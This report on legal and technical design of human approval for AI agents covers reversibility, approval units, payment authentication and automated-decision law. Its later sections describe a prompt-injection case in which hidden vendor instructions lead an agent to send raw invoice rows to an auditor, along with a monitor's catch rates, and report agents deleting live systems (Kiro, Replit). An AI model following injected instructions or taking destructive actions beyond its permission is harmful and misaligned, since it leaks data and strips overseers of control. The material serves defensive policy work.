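| Paying a supplier €4,200, already settled | The money is back | Yes for a regular supplier, no for a thief | The amount, and whether the two sides will trade again |
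| Releasing new software | Every machine runs the old version | Yes on the company's own servers, usually no on customers' devices | Releasing to a few users first |
| Reading a confidential file | Nobody new holds the contents | Yes, until something leaves the agent's session | Whether the agent can send anything out |

Whether a mistaken demand letter is reversible depends on which state of affairs the statute protects. The company can't make a customer unread a demand for a debt she has already paid, but a prompt apology can correct her belief that she owes money. If the statute protects only that belief, the letter is reversible, provided she hasn't paid again in the meantime. A drafter who also wants to protect her from the fright would have to write that into the statute.

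Whether the payment is reversible depends on its size. The paper supplier invoices ten times a month, so the company can normally recover a duplicate payment of €4,200 within about three days by withholding the next payment. Recovering an overpayment of €42,000 this way would take ten invoices, or a month. With T at seven days, only the small payment is reversible, although the agent makes the same tool call in both cases.

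Rolling back a software release restores the previous version of the program but may leave the new version's effects in place. If the new version wrote wrong balances into customers' records for two hours, the old version will still display those wrong balances after the rollback.

Reading a confidential file can lead to a leak that cannot be undone, so a definition of irreversible actions that covers only changes to stored data would miss this risk. Once the agent has read the file, the contents are in the text that the model works from, and perhaps in logs and on the model provider's servers. If an instruction hidden in an invoice then leads the agent to send an email, the contents can go with it. Requiring approval for every read would be impractical for an agent that reads 1,200 invoices and records a day. It makes more sense to require approval for messages to new addresses once the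 agent has read a file that the company has marked confidential, because that is the last point at which anyone can prevent the leak.

### Irreversible and high-impact

An action's impact and its reversibility vary independently. Marking an invoice as paid and sending a customer a thank-you note both have little impact, but a clerk can undo only the first. Deleting the only copy of a signed contract is both high-impact and irreversible. Changing a supplier's bank details takes seconds to undo, but it is among the most dangerous things the agent does because the next payment may go to a thief.

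Huang and Zhou sort actions along both dimensions in their design for an approval gate. Software first blocks actions that a rule forbids, then allows those a rule marks as low-risk, and sends the rest to a person. They warn that a coarse classification blocks safe actions and that a very fine one is hard to maintain.

A statute that requires approval for actions that are high-impact *or* irreversible can cover far more than one that requires approval only for actions that are both. Suppose the accounts agent's high-impact actions are the forty on its narrow list, and its irreversible actions are all 250 letters, the eight deletions without a backup, and ten payments to payees with whom the company will not deal again, two of them above €10,000. The "or" rule, which IMDA's phrase "high-stakes or irreversible" suggests, would stop 283 actions a day, while the rule requiring both would stop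 25.

The "or" rule sends reviewers too many ordinary letters, and the "and" rule lets changed bank details through. Choosing a better period T solves much of the problem. A person has to review an irreversible action beforehand, but can review a reversible one afterwards, as long as they do so before it causes harm. For a change to a supplier's bank details, T should therefore end when the next payment to that supplier goes out. If the agent changes the details at 9:00 and pays at 9:05, no clerk can realistically undo the change in time, so it counts as irreversible under the "and" rule as well.

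AI researchers ran into a similar difficulty before agents built on language models existed. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind built a small simulated room where an agent taking the quickest route to its goal would push a box into a corner and be unable to get it out. One remedy was to deduct points whenever the agent could no longer return to its starting state. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, also at DeepMind, pointed out that under such a penalty, an agent that has broken one vase loses nothing more by breaking the rest. They proposed measuring how many states the agent had made harder to reach, compared with a baseline. That works in a toy world where a program can list every state, but a program can't do that for a company's dealings with its customers.

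### Irreparable harm and irreversible disruption

Courts have long asked a related question, whether harm would be irreparable, when someone seeks a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains the other side before trial. The federal trial court for southern New York, S.D.N.Y. (2014), quoted the test from the Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Winter*. The claimant must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer "irreparable harm" without the order, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the order would serve the public interest.

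Irreparable harm, in the legal sense, is different from irreversible harm. Open Casebook's *A. L. K. Corp. v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc* explains that harm is irreparable when money cannot remedy it, for instance when life or limb is in danger or the law bars later recovery. *Irreparable Benefits*, a law article, adds that courts call patent harms irreparable mainly because they are hard to value, although a later payment could fully compensate most of them. If the agent destroys a stack of paper samples, nobody can restore them, but a court would not call the harm irreparable because the company can pay for them. An approval rule that copied this test would exempt nearly every action whose victim could later sue for damages, including the late payment to the carpenter.

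A recent dispute over an AI agent shows how broadly irreversibility can be interpreted. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon an injunction against the AI company Perplexity, whose browser Comet shops on Amazon for its users. According to Search Engine Journal, she found that Amazon would suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, and wrote that Perplexity had made clear it would continue. Her concern was evidently with ongoing conduct, whereas an approval gate deals with one purchase at a time. Stays kept the injunction from taking effect, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), and the appeals court then vacated it for a different reason. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* summarises the court's reasoning that the user, with the tool's help, is the one who accesses Amazon's site. The Institute had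 filed a brief against Amazon's reading of the law.

The EU's AI Act uses the word "irreversible" in its definition of a "serious incident", which includes "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure" (European Commission, *Article 3*). The definition triggers a report after the event but does not require approval before it. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system has at most two days to report such a disruption, ten days if someone has died, and fifteen days for most other serious incidents (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*).

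The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists signs that a disruption is irreversible, including a need to rebuild physical infrastructure, the contamination of water, soil or air, and the loss of essential records that nobody can reliably restore or reconstruct. It also lists a disabled rail junction or power substation that takes years to replace. In the definition above, that puts T at years and C at the price of a substation. This threshold suits a rule about national infrastructure but is too high for a company's approval gate, because almost nothing an accounts agent does would meet it. A company can still use the guidance's test of whether records can be reconstructed. If the agent deletes a ledger and staff can retype it from paper invoices, the deletion is reversible, though it takes staff time.

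Under the draft, a provider that can't tell within two days whether the disruption is irreversible should submit an initial report anyway. An approval rule could similarly require human approval whenever the deployer does not know whether it could undo an action.

### The Kiro deletion

The Kiro outage of December 2025 is a good test of the definition, partly because the parties disagree about what went wrong. *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*, published by The Decoder, cites a Financial Times report that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that a 13-hour outage followed. The newspaper also quoted a senior AWS employee who described at least two outages as "small but entirely foreseeable" after engineers let an AI agent work without intervention.

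In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It described the event as extremely limited, affecting only Cost Explorer, the service that shows customers what they spend, in one of its 39 regions. Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption, and it called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". It did not mention a deletion or say how long the interruption lasted.

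By the newspaper's account, the deletion was reversible for Amazon if T is a day but not if T is an hour. Kiro also reportedly planned to recreate what it deleted, so if a rule had required it to say whether its action was reversible, it might well have answered yes.

The dispute over the cause is narrower than it looks, because Amazon blamed what OWASP would call excessive permissions but responded partly by requiring a form of human approval. The article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* quotes Amazon as saying that Kiro by default "requests authorisation before taking any action", but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It adds that the engineers in both incidents did not need the second person's approval that is normally required. Amazon afterwards introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

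### The share of irreversible actions

The best available measurement is in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which found that "only 0.8% of actions appear to be irreversible", and gave the example of an email to a customer. The figure comes from a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' software made through Anthropic's public interface, so it represents about 8,000 calls. Anthropic had Claude, its own AI model, classify each call from its context, such as the instructions and the preceding conversation.

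The method limits what can be concluded from the figure. Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data, though they checked the classifications against internal data where possible. Claude judged each call in isolation, so it would miss a leak that consisted of a harmless-looking read followed by a harmless-looking upload. The researchers could not tell whether a call had real effects or was part of a test. The sample covers one company's models, from late 2025 to early 2026.

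The sample probably understates the share of irreversible actions in office work. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, and programmers usually keep every earlier version of their files. The researchers also sampled calls rather than deployments, which gives more weight to agents that edit files hundreds of times in a row. At 0.8 per cent, the accounts agent would take sixteen irreversible actions a day. If each of its 250 letters counts as irreversible, as Anthropic's own example suggests, letters alone make up 12.5 per cent of its actions, more than fifteen times the measured share.

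The post reports a single figure based on a yes-or-no classification and defines "irreversible" precisely only in an appendix. A legislature can reasonably infer that most agent actions today, especially in coding, would not need approval under a rule limited to irreversible actions. It can't use the figure to predict how many actions a bank or a wholesaler would have to approve.

### Making actions reversible by law

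Whether an action is reversible depends on its circumstances, so a law can make an action reversible by requiring delays, drafts, backups or recall periods, though each of these shifts the burden elsewhere.

A delay holds the action for a fixed time, during which anyone can cancel it, so it helps only if someone checks. Suppose a share *q* of payments is wrong, staff notice a wrong one during the delay with probability *p*, and each wrong payment that goes through costs the company *L*. The delay is worthwhile when *q* × *p* × *L* exceeds the cost of holding one payment. If one payment in a thousand is wrong, staff catch half of those, and the loss is €42,000, the company should accept a delay that costs up to €21 per payment. Holding the paper supplier's €4,200 overnight costs almost nothing, unless the supplier is waiting for the money before it releases a delivery. EU law requires banks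 to complete an instant transfer within ten seconds, so the company would have to hold the payment before sending the order to its bank.

Waiting for approval can do harm. If an agent must wait a day to block a stolen customer login, the thief can use the account for another day. A statute should therefore exempt actions meant to stop damage, and it will need to define that exemption.

A system that holds each draft until a person sends it has an approval gate, so someone has to read all 250 letters. A one-hour delay, after which each draft goes out unless someone stops it, takes less labour but protects less, because busy staff are unlikely to intervene.

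Backups work well for deletions, but they take up storage and give attackers another copy to steal. The company has to keep them where the agent's credential can't access them, or one injected instruction can make the agent delete both the file and its backup. Backups can also conflict with data protection law, which limits how long a company may keep personal data. Some of the accounts agent's thirty daily deletions may be made to comply with that limit, and those should be permanent. A statute could allow a short backup period and require the company to destroy the copy when it ends.

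A recall period gives the party that acted, or the party it acted on, a limited time to undo the action. EU consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within fourteen days and can reclaim a direct debit within eight weeks. The cost falls on whoever has to return the money. If the wholesale company could recall any payment its agent made for eight weeks, the carpenter could not safely spend the €9,000 he had earned until that period ended. A recall right that protects companies from their own agents would in effect make suppliers insure those companies against their agents' mistakes.

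A legislature could offer these measures as an alternative to approval, exempting an action from the gate if the deployer had shown in a drill that staff notice a planted mistake and restore the earlier state within T and at cost C. This would reward companies for building a working undo, which protects them even when reviewers are tired, and it would expose untested backups. The exemption could not cover sending a customer list or a confidential contract to an outsider, because no drill can show that the recipient has forgotten it. Those messages would still need a hold or a gate before they are sent.

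## What exactly a person approves

An approval requirement protects people only if the agent then does what the person agreed to. Suppose the accounts agent asks to pay the paper supplier and a clerk presses "approve". She may have approved this one payment of €4,200, today's whole payment run, everything the agent does until she goes home, or every future payment to that supplier. A statute that requires only "human approval" allows all four readings, and a busy company will prefer the widest because it takes the fewest clicks.

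### Four units of approval

| Unit | What the clerk knows when she agrees | What the agent may do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A single action | The payee, account and amount of one payment | Make that payment, once |
| A plan | The kinds of step and their order, such as "match invoices with orders, then pay those that match" | Carry out the steps, with payees and amounts she has not seen |
| A session | The task she is starting and roughly which tools the agent has | Anything of the permitted kind until the session ends |
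| A standing permission, such as "always allow" | The one action that prompted the question | Every later action of that class, until someone withdraws the permission |

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security add-ons as of April 2026, relying on public documentation for the products. Fifteen of the 21 products ask for approval while the agent runs, mostly for one command or call at a time. Approving each action separately should give the person the most information, but many of these prompts show only the raw command on a single line, and some just ask whether to allow the action. A clerk approving a payment from the raw command would see the account number but not that it had changed the week before.

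Plan approval replaces many small questions with one decision before the work starts. The survey describes two versions. ACE, an academic design, asks the user to approve an abstract plan instead of each step. Devin, an agent that writes software, submits a plan the user can comment on, then asks for a second review when the code is finished. Wang and colleagues note that an abstract plan is easier to understand than a series of commands but hides detail.

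For the accounts agent, that detail includes the amounts. If the clerk approves "pay every invoice that matches an order" and the agent misreads €420.00 as €42,000, the mistaken payment may well fall within the plan. Agents also change their plans as they work, so a statute that accepts plan approval should at least require a person to approve any step outside the plan. Devin's second review suggests a better arrangement for payments, in which the agent prepares the day's payments and the clerk approves the finished list before any money leaves. This would not help if the plan's early steps had already sent letters to customers.

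Session approval covers events that have not happened yet. GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line assistant, lets a user grant permissions for a whole session. If the clerk grants the accounts agent similar permissions at 9 a.m. and it reads an invoice with hidden instructions at 3 p.m., it can follow them without further approval. The agent runs all day, so one session could include 2,000 actions. A statute that uses the word "session" therefore has to limit it by time or task.

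"Always allow" is the most common way for products to reduce interruptions, and the survey rates it worst for long-term security. Each click adds to what the agent may do without asking. Wang and colleagues found only two products, Cursor's administrator settings and OpenClaw, that explicitly support narrowing these permissions, and none that showed users how much the agent's permissions had grown during a session. They trace the deletion of a live database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to an overly broad configuration that gave the agent write access to live systems during a development task.

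### One amount and one payee

European payment law contains the most exact rule on what an approval covers. Before an online payment, the payer's bank must normally apply strong customer authentication, which means checking at least two of three things about the payer, namely something they know, such as a password, something they have, such as a phone, and a physical trait, such as a fingerprint. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets the technical rules. The check produces an authentication code, which the bank may accept only once.

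Article 5 adds a requirement called dynamic linking. The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the code must be specific to both. Changing either one invalidates the code. If the clerk confirms a €4,200 payment to the paper supplier in the bank's app and someone then alters the account number, the code no longer matches the payment, and the bank must refuse the payment. The bank must also protect the information on the payer's screen, so that malicious software can't display €4,200 while the code covers €42,000.

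For a batch of payments, the regulation requires the code to be specific to the total amount and the specified payees. On a literal reading, the code would remain valid if €5,000 moved from one listed supplier to another, since the total and the list would stay the same. A statute on agents could close this gap by tying the approval to the amount for each payee.

The duty falls on the bank, which every payment has to pass through, so the rule provides what OWASP calls complete mediation. But a code tied to amount and payee does not stop a false invoice, because the clerk sees the correct amount and payee and is mistaken about why she is paying. A thief's account number can also appear under a familiar name. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), euro-area banks have therefore had to offer a check of name against account since 9 October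 2025. The rule applies to companies, but Article 17 allows banks to skip strong authentication on dedicated corporate payment channels that the authorities consider equally secure, so a wholesaler that pays through such a channel may never see a code.

### The equivalent for other actions

The amount and payee are a good basis for approving a payment because they are short, are fixed beforehand, and determine how much money can be misdirected and to whom. Other actions need different details.

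| Action | What the approval should cover | What should void it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a mail | Every recipient, including hidden copies, the full text and the attachments | A new recipient, an edited sentence, a newer version of the attached file |
| Deleting files | A list of the files and their versions, and the system that holds them | A file added to the list, or a change to a file on it |
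| Changing a record | The record, the field, the old value and the new value | Anyone else's change to that field in the meantime |

Software can check, with little computation, that the material hasn't changed since the reviewer approved it. At approval, the software calculates a fingerprint of the material, a short code that changes if a single character does. It recalculates the fingerprint just before the action and stops if the two differ. Some tools, such as LangChain's, let the reviewer edit an action before approving it, and the software must then calculate the fingerprint from the edited version.

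Approval of a record change should include the old value as well as the new one, because someone else may change the record while the request waits. Suppose a customer owes €900 and pays €500, and the agent asks a clerk to approve setting her balance to €400. Before the clerk responds, a colleague enters a new €300 order, which brings the balance to €1,200. If the clerk's approval covers only the new value, the agent's edit will remove the €300 from her balance.

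Deletions go wrong when the clerk approves a rule instead of a list of files. "Delete all files older than seven years" might cover thirty files on Monday and three hundred on Tuesday, if someone imports an old archive in between.

Tying an approval to the text of a letter is easy, but making sure the approval is informed is harder. The clerk can compare a payment's amount and payee with an invoice in seconds, but she has to read a whole letter because one sentence can turn a reminder into a threat. The company can make letters quicker to check by restricting the agent to fixed templates. The clerk would then approve the template, the customer and the sum claimed, which is only slightly more to check than an amount and a payee.

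### Approved steps that add up to a forbidden result

Even when an approval matches its action exactly, it can miss harm that results only from several actions combined, as with split payments. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, November 2026) describes another case, in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look acceptable, so a careful reviewer approves, and the auditor receives the raw rows against the user's instructions.

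No one approved the harmful result. The agent's earlier steps, reading a note and writing a file, were probably too harmless to require approval, and sending the file was harmful only because of them. Tying the approval to a specific recipient and file would not help, since the agent sends exactly the file that the reviewer approved.

The paper's remedy is an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. A separate monitor records what the agent's tools did and ignores the agent's account of it. If the agent builds a file from several sources, the monitor records all of them as the file's ancestry, including any that contributed little or nothing. Before the file goes out, the monitor compares the file's ancestry with the user's restriction and classes the action as allowed, a violation, or unknown if the record is incomplete. The screen doesn't show the reviewer this verdict. It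 quotes the user's original instruction, gives the exact action, and states the combined effect in a sentence, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and sending it would transfer them to the auditor. Each claim links to the recorded events behind it.

Hossain and colleagues tested the screen on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. They assigned 20 people to each of four screens. Each person decided on 12 requests, six of which the user's instructions forbade, for a total of 960 decisions.

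| What the screen showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

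Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. Arranging the facts around the consequence cut wrong approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the arrangement may have had no effect. Where the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with each screen. Reviewers in an office would probably do worse than these volunteers, who had reason to stay alert because half the requests they saw were forbidden. The screens also always stated the consequence correctly, which a real monitor would not always do.

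The researchers tested the monitor separately, with two small open-weight models and 24 attack templates not used in its development. This time no person took part, and software blocked every action that the monitor classed as a violation or as unknown. Without the block, the agents carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 attacked runs. With it, those numbers fell to 6 and 7, but each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. When the monitor saw only part of the agent's activity, it caught 64 per cent of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86 per cent, and the share of legitimate runs completed fell to 77 per cent.

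A restriction as clear as "summary totals only" is therefore better left to software, with a person deciding where the record has gaps, as Hossain and colleagues also suggest. The study also supports a modest legal rule that approval screens must show, from system records, the user's instruction and the origin of whatever the agent is about to send. The evidence does not yet justify prescribing one layout.

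### Exemptions that run out

Payment law also permits standing approvals. Each exemption from strong authentication covers a defined class of payments, and under most of them, certain events make authentication necessary again.

| Exemption in Regulation 2018/389 | What passes without a check | What brings the check back |
|---|---|---|
| Small online payments | Up to €30 each | Earlier unchecked payments above €100 in total, or more than five of them |
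| Contactless payments in shops | Up to €50 each | Earlier unchecked payments above €150 in total, or more than five of them |
| Trusted payees | Payments to anyone on the payer's list | Any addition or change to the list |
| Recurring payments | The same amount to the same payee | Any change to the series |
| Low-risk payments | Payments that the bank's own analysis rates as low-risk, up to a set amount | Warning signs in the payment, or too much fraud at the bank |

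The counters include only earlier payments. If a payer makes a series of €30 online payments, the fourth needs no check because the previous three total €90. The fifth needs one because the previous four total €120. The text joins the two counters with "or", so a bank that relies only on the number of payments could let a sixth through without a check, bringing the total to €180. A drafter who wants both limits to apply should write "and".

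The trusted-payee list is the closest equivalent to "always allow payments to this supplier". It is stricter because adding a name requires its own strong authentication, whereas an agent product typically offers "always allow" as an extra button beside "allow". But it is just as permissive about amounts. Article 13 sets no maximum, so a duplicate invoice from a trusted supplier can be paid without further approval unless the bank's fraud monitoring stops it.

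If a bank's fraud rate for a type of payment stays above the official reference rate for two consecutive quarters, the bank must stop using the low-risk payment exemption for that type and range of amounts. It may resume only after a quarter at or below the reference rate. A law on agents could similarly withdraw standing permissions when spot checks find too many errors.

The regulation's preamble also distinguishes reading account information from starting payments. A customer can give a read-only service a standing mandate for chosen accounts, but a service that starts payments needs consent for each one. The accounts agent could likewise have one permission for its 1,200 daily reads and separate approvals for at least its larger payments.

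These figures date from 2018. The version amended up to September 2023, also from the European Commission, still lists both small-payment exemptions. According to Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026), the EU is replacing the underlying directive with a Payment Services Regulation that covers strong authentication, among other subjects. The Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026, as Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) reports, and Parliament provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December. The Paypers expects the main changes to apply from late 2028 at the earliest.

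It is less clear whether the limits will change then. The law firm Matheson's *PSD3 and PSR published* describes the final texts as more detailed and prescriptive in several areas, including strong authentication. The summaries by The Paypers and Legal 500 cover fraud refunds and name checks but mention no new limits for small payments. The limits remain €30 and €50 until the new rules apply.

A coming change that is useful for agents will require banks to give customers a dashboard that shows which outside services can access their accounts and lets them withdraw that access. Scott McInnes of the law firm Bird & Bird, interviewed by Ifrim (2026) in *The strategic impact of PSD3 and PSR*, says these dashboards will give users more visibility and control over permissions they have already granted. Most agent products lack such a dashboard.

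### Payments under an agent's mandate

A payment mandate is a person's advance instruction that lets an agent pay on stated conditions. The finance director might tell the accounts agent to pay any invoice that matches an order, up to €5,000. European law has no exemption designed for such mandates. The exemption for recurring payments requires the same amount and payee each time, and the trusted-payee list requires names that the director may not know yet. The agent would have to rely on the bank's risk analysis or on a corporate channel, and neither checks whether the payment met the director's conditions.

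China's payment industry has started to write rules for such mandates. The Payment and Clearing Association of China, a self-regulatory body supervised by the central bank, released a convention for its members on 24 August 2026. According to Yicai Global's *China’s Payment, Clearing Association Issues Pact to Prevent Risks From Agentic Payments* (2026), members that offer agent payments must clearly define what a user has authorised, rigorously verify the user's identity and the intention behind a transaction, and apply measures such as transaction limits. They must also sign agreements with users on who bears which losses, and file records with the association before launch. A senior official of the association said that members are mainly responsible for users' accounts and funds.

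The duty to verify intention is new. Dynamic linking verifies that the payer agreed to a specific amount and payee. Under a mandate, the payer may never have seen either, so the bank has to verify that the payment fits what she asked for. It can do that only if the mandate is precise enough to check. "Up to €5,000 per invoice, only where an order exists" is precise enough if the bank or the company's payment server can see the orders, but "Keep the warehouse stocked" is too vague to check.

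Wang Pengbo, an analyst quoted by Yicai Global, expects agent payments to develop in three stages: the agent assists a person who pays, then pays by itself under preset conditions, then pays under generalised conditions. He says most applications are still at the first stage. A rule that ties each approval to an amount and a payee suits that stage. Preset conditions need caps and counters. Nobody has yet written equivalent rules for generalised conditions, and until someone does, a law could reasonably refuse to count them as approval of a high-impact payment.

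### Number against content

Narrower approvals convey more about each action, but a company needs more of them. For example, if the paper supplier sends ten invoices of €4,200 a month, approving each one separately takes ten approvals, while a single approval covering all ten conveys less about any particular invoice.

| What the clerk approves | Approvals | What can leave without a further approval |
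|---|---|---|
| Each payment | 120 a year | Nothing |
| A finished list each month | 12 a year | Nothing beyond the list |
| Payments up to €5,000 each and €45,000 a month, for one year | 1 a year | €45,000 a month, to this supplier's present account |
| "Always allow payments to this supplier" | 1, with no end date | Whatever the agent's credential permits |

The monthly list works better than its place in the table suggests. If the supplier bills twice for one delivery, a clerk who approves payments one at a time may not remember the earlier one, but on the list the two lines appear together. A wider approval can therefore reveal more if it covers finished actions and the list is short enough to read. But a monthly list makes suppliers wait until the end of the month, so the company would probably use weekly lists.

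Wang and colleagues argue that no mechanism in use gives strong protection with little effort. They see screening by risk, in which software asks a person only about actions that look dangerous, as a way to do both. In controlled experiments, a research system called RTBAS used this method to stop every targeted attack while reducing the agent's usefulness by 2 per cent, but none of the 21 products had adopted it. Users who find the prompts too frequent can often turn them all off, so a law that requires the narrowest unit of approval everywhere may result in less approval than one that allows some wider units.

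For high-impact actions, a statute should accept approval of a single action or of a finished list in which every line is fixed. It could allow standing permissions for other actions, and for routine payments, if each permission states the class of action, a cap per action, a cap per period and an end date. A person should have to set up a standing permission separately from approving an individual action, because a clerk checking one €4,200 invoice has no reason to think about next year's. The permission should lapse if the supplier's bank details change, just as a payment code becomes invalid when the payee changes.

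## When human approval is meaningful in law

An approval can be tied to one payee and one amount and still be meaningless, for example if the clerk who gave it had no power to refuse. Courts and legislatures faced this problem before AI agents were common, in disputes over credit scores and dismissed drivers. Companies claimed that a person had made the decision, while the people affected claimed that software had. Courts and legislatures have since developed tests for distinguishing human decisions from automated ones. Several of these tests determine whether the rules on automated decisions apply, so companies have a motive to overstate human involvement.

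### Token involvement under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but a company cannot avoid it "by fabricating human involvement", according to joint guidelines that the EU's national data protection authorities revised in 2018. The guidelines reject a literal reading of "solely", under which one click by an employee would exempt any decision. They require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", by a person who has "the authority and competence to change the decision" and considers all the relevant data. For example, a decision remains solely automated if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result.

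Suppose the accounts agent recommends closing four sole traders' credit accounts a day, and a clerk closes every one. Her record alone does not prove that her involvement is token, because the agent may have been right each time. Under the guidelines, it matters whether she looked at the payment history and could have kept an account open.

Even when a contract or the person's consent allows a fully automated decision, the company must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The guidelines also require that whoever handles the request has the power to change the outcome.

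### Scores that others follow

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to pay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the banks made the decisions.

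In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU held that calculating a person's credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with that person. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused loans when the score was too low.

The Court's main concern was a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could have demanded an explanation from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, but SCHUFA would not have owed one. The Court did not specify how heavily a lender must rely on a score before the rule applies.

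The ruling matters for agents because their output feeds into later steps. Suppose one agent at the wholesale company labels customers "keep" or "close", and a clerk relies on the label to approve each closure. By analogy with SCHUFA, the labelling is the decision, and the clerk only carries it out. Her approval adds protection only if she checks something other than the label, such as whether the customer's last payment arrived and whether the agent recorded it.

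### The Uber drivers

Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software signalled fraud. Uber told the Dutch courts that employees on a specialist risk team had investigated the signals and that two of them had to agree before an account was deactivated. A district court accepted this explanation in 2021.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion in April 2023. Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and nobody had spoken with the drivers before the decision. The court concluded that the human intervention was not much more than "a purely symbolic act" (in the usual English translation) and treated the deactivations as automated decisions under Article 22.

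Uber's defence described a procedure in which two employees had to agree. A drafter might well have written that rule into a statute, but the appeal court wanted evidence about the employees and what they did. The absence of any conversation with the person affected also matters for agents, because that person often knows the one fact that would change the outcome. When the accounts agent proposes a payment to a supplier's new bank account, the best check is to ring the supplier on a number the company already had, because an approver who looks only at the screen cannot learn that the supplier never changed banks.

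### "Meaningful human involvement" in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This puts the idea behind the EU guidelines into statute. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires whoever applies the test to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated evaluation of a person.

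The Act also made less depend on whether human involvement is meaningful. The EU version of Article 22 generally prohibits solely automated decisions with serious effects unless an exception applies. The British version generally permits them, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records, provided the company informs people, hears their objections and offers human intervention. A company in Britain that wrongly claims meaningful involvement is therefore mainly avoiding these safeguards rather than a prohibition.

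Ministers can make regulations on whether particular cases count as meaningful involvement. That power suits a technology that changes quickly. A minister could use it to declare that approving fifty payments with one click does not count, but could also use it to declare that some convenient routine does.

### Two American definitions

California's privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), has written a more detailed test in its *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026). The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. That part covers technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Under the definition of human involvement, quoted by the law firm Faegre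 Drinker (2025), the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, must "review and analyze" it together with any other relevant information, and must have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitate[s]" human decisions, according to CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, so a system that shaped a person's judgement could have fallen under the rules even if the person made the final choice. After public comments, the agency narrowed the definition to what it called the higher-risk use, "a use without any human involvement", to simplify compliance and bring the rules closer to those elsewhere. It reserved the right to revisit the definition.

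Littler, a law firm that advises employers, notes that they can remove a technology from these rules "entirely" by ensuring meaningful human involvement in their employment decisions. If the involvement is real, that is the result the agency wanted. But the employer is the first to judge whether it is real, and if it decides that it is, it does not have to provide the notices and opt-outs that would tell people a machine was involved.

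Colorado's statute, whose definition of a consequential decision supplied one of the tests for high impact, avoids this problem. The law in Colorado General Assembly's text covers systems that "materially influence" a decision, for instance by scoring or recommending, even where a person decides. A deployer therefore gains no exemption by adding a reviewer. The statute also defines with unusual care the human review that consumers can request. "Meaningful human review" requires a designated individual with authority to "approve, modify, or override" the decision, who:

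- considers relevant, available primary evidence;
- is trained to conduct the review;
- "does not default to the system output";
- has enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of inputs and the principal factors behind it.

The system's developer must give deployers instructions for the review, where applicable. The words "primary evidence" are particularly useful when the system is an agent. If the accounts agent writes "customer has ignored three reminders", the reviewer would have to open the reminders and check whether they went to the right address. California's phrase "any other information that is relevant" probably requires the same check, but a busy reviewer could more easily read it as permission to look only at the agent's notes.

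The weakness of the Colorado review is that it comes only after an adverse decision. A rule on agents could use the same definition but require the review before the action.

### Firing by software alone

On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed Senate Bill 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, which applies from 1 July 2027. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), employers may not "rely solely on an ADS" to discipline or dismiss someone. An ADS is an automated decision system, which produces outputs such as scores or recommendations. An employer that "primarily relies" on the system's output must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If the human can't do so, or finds the output "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", the employer may not use the output for the decision.

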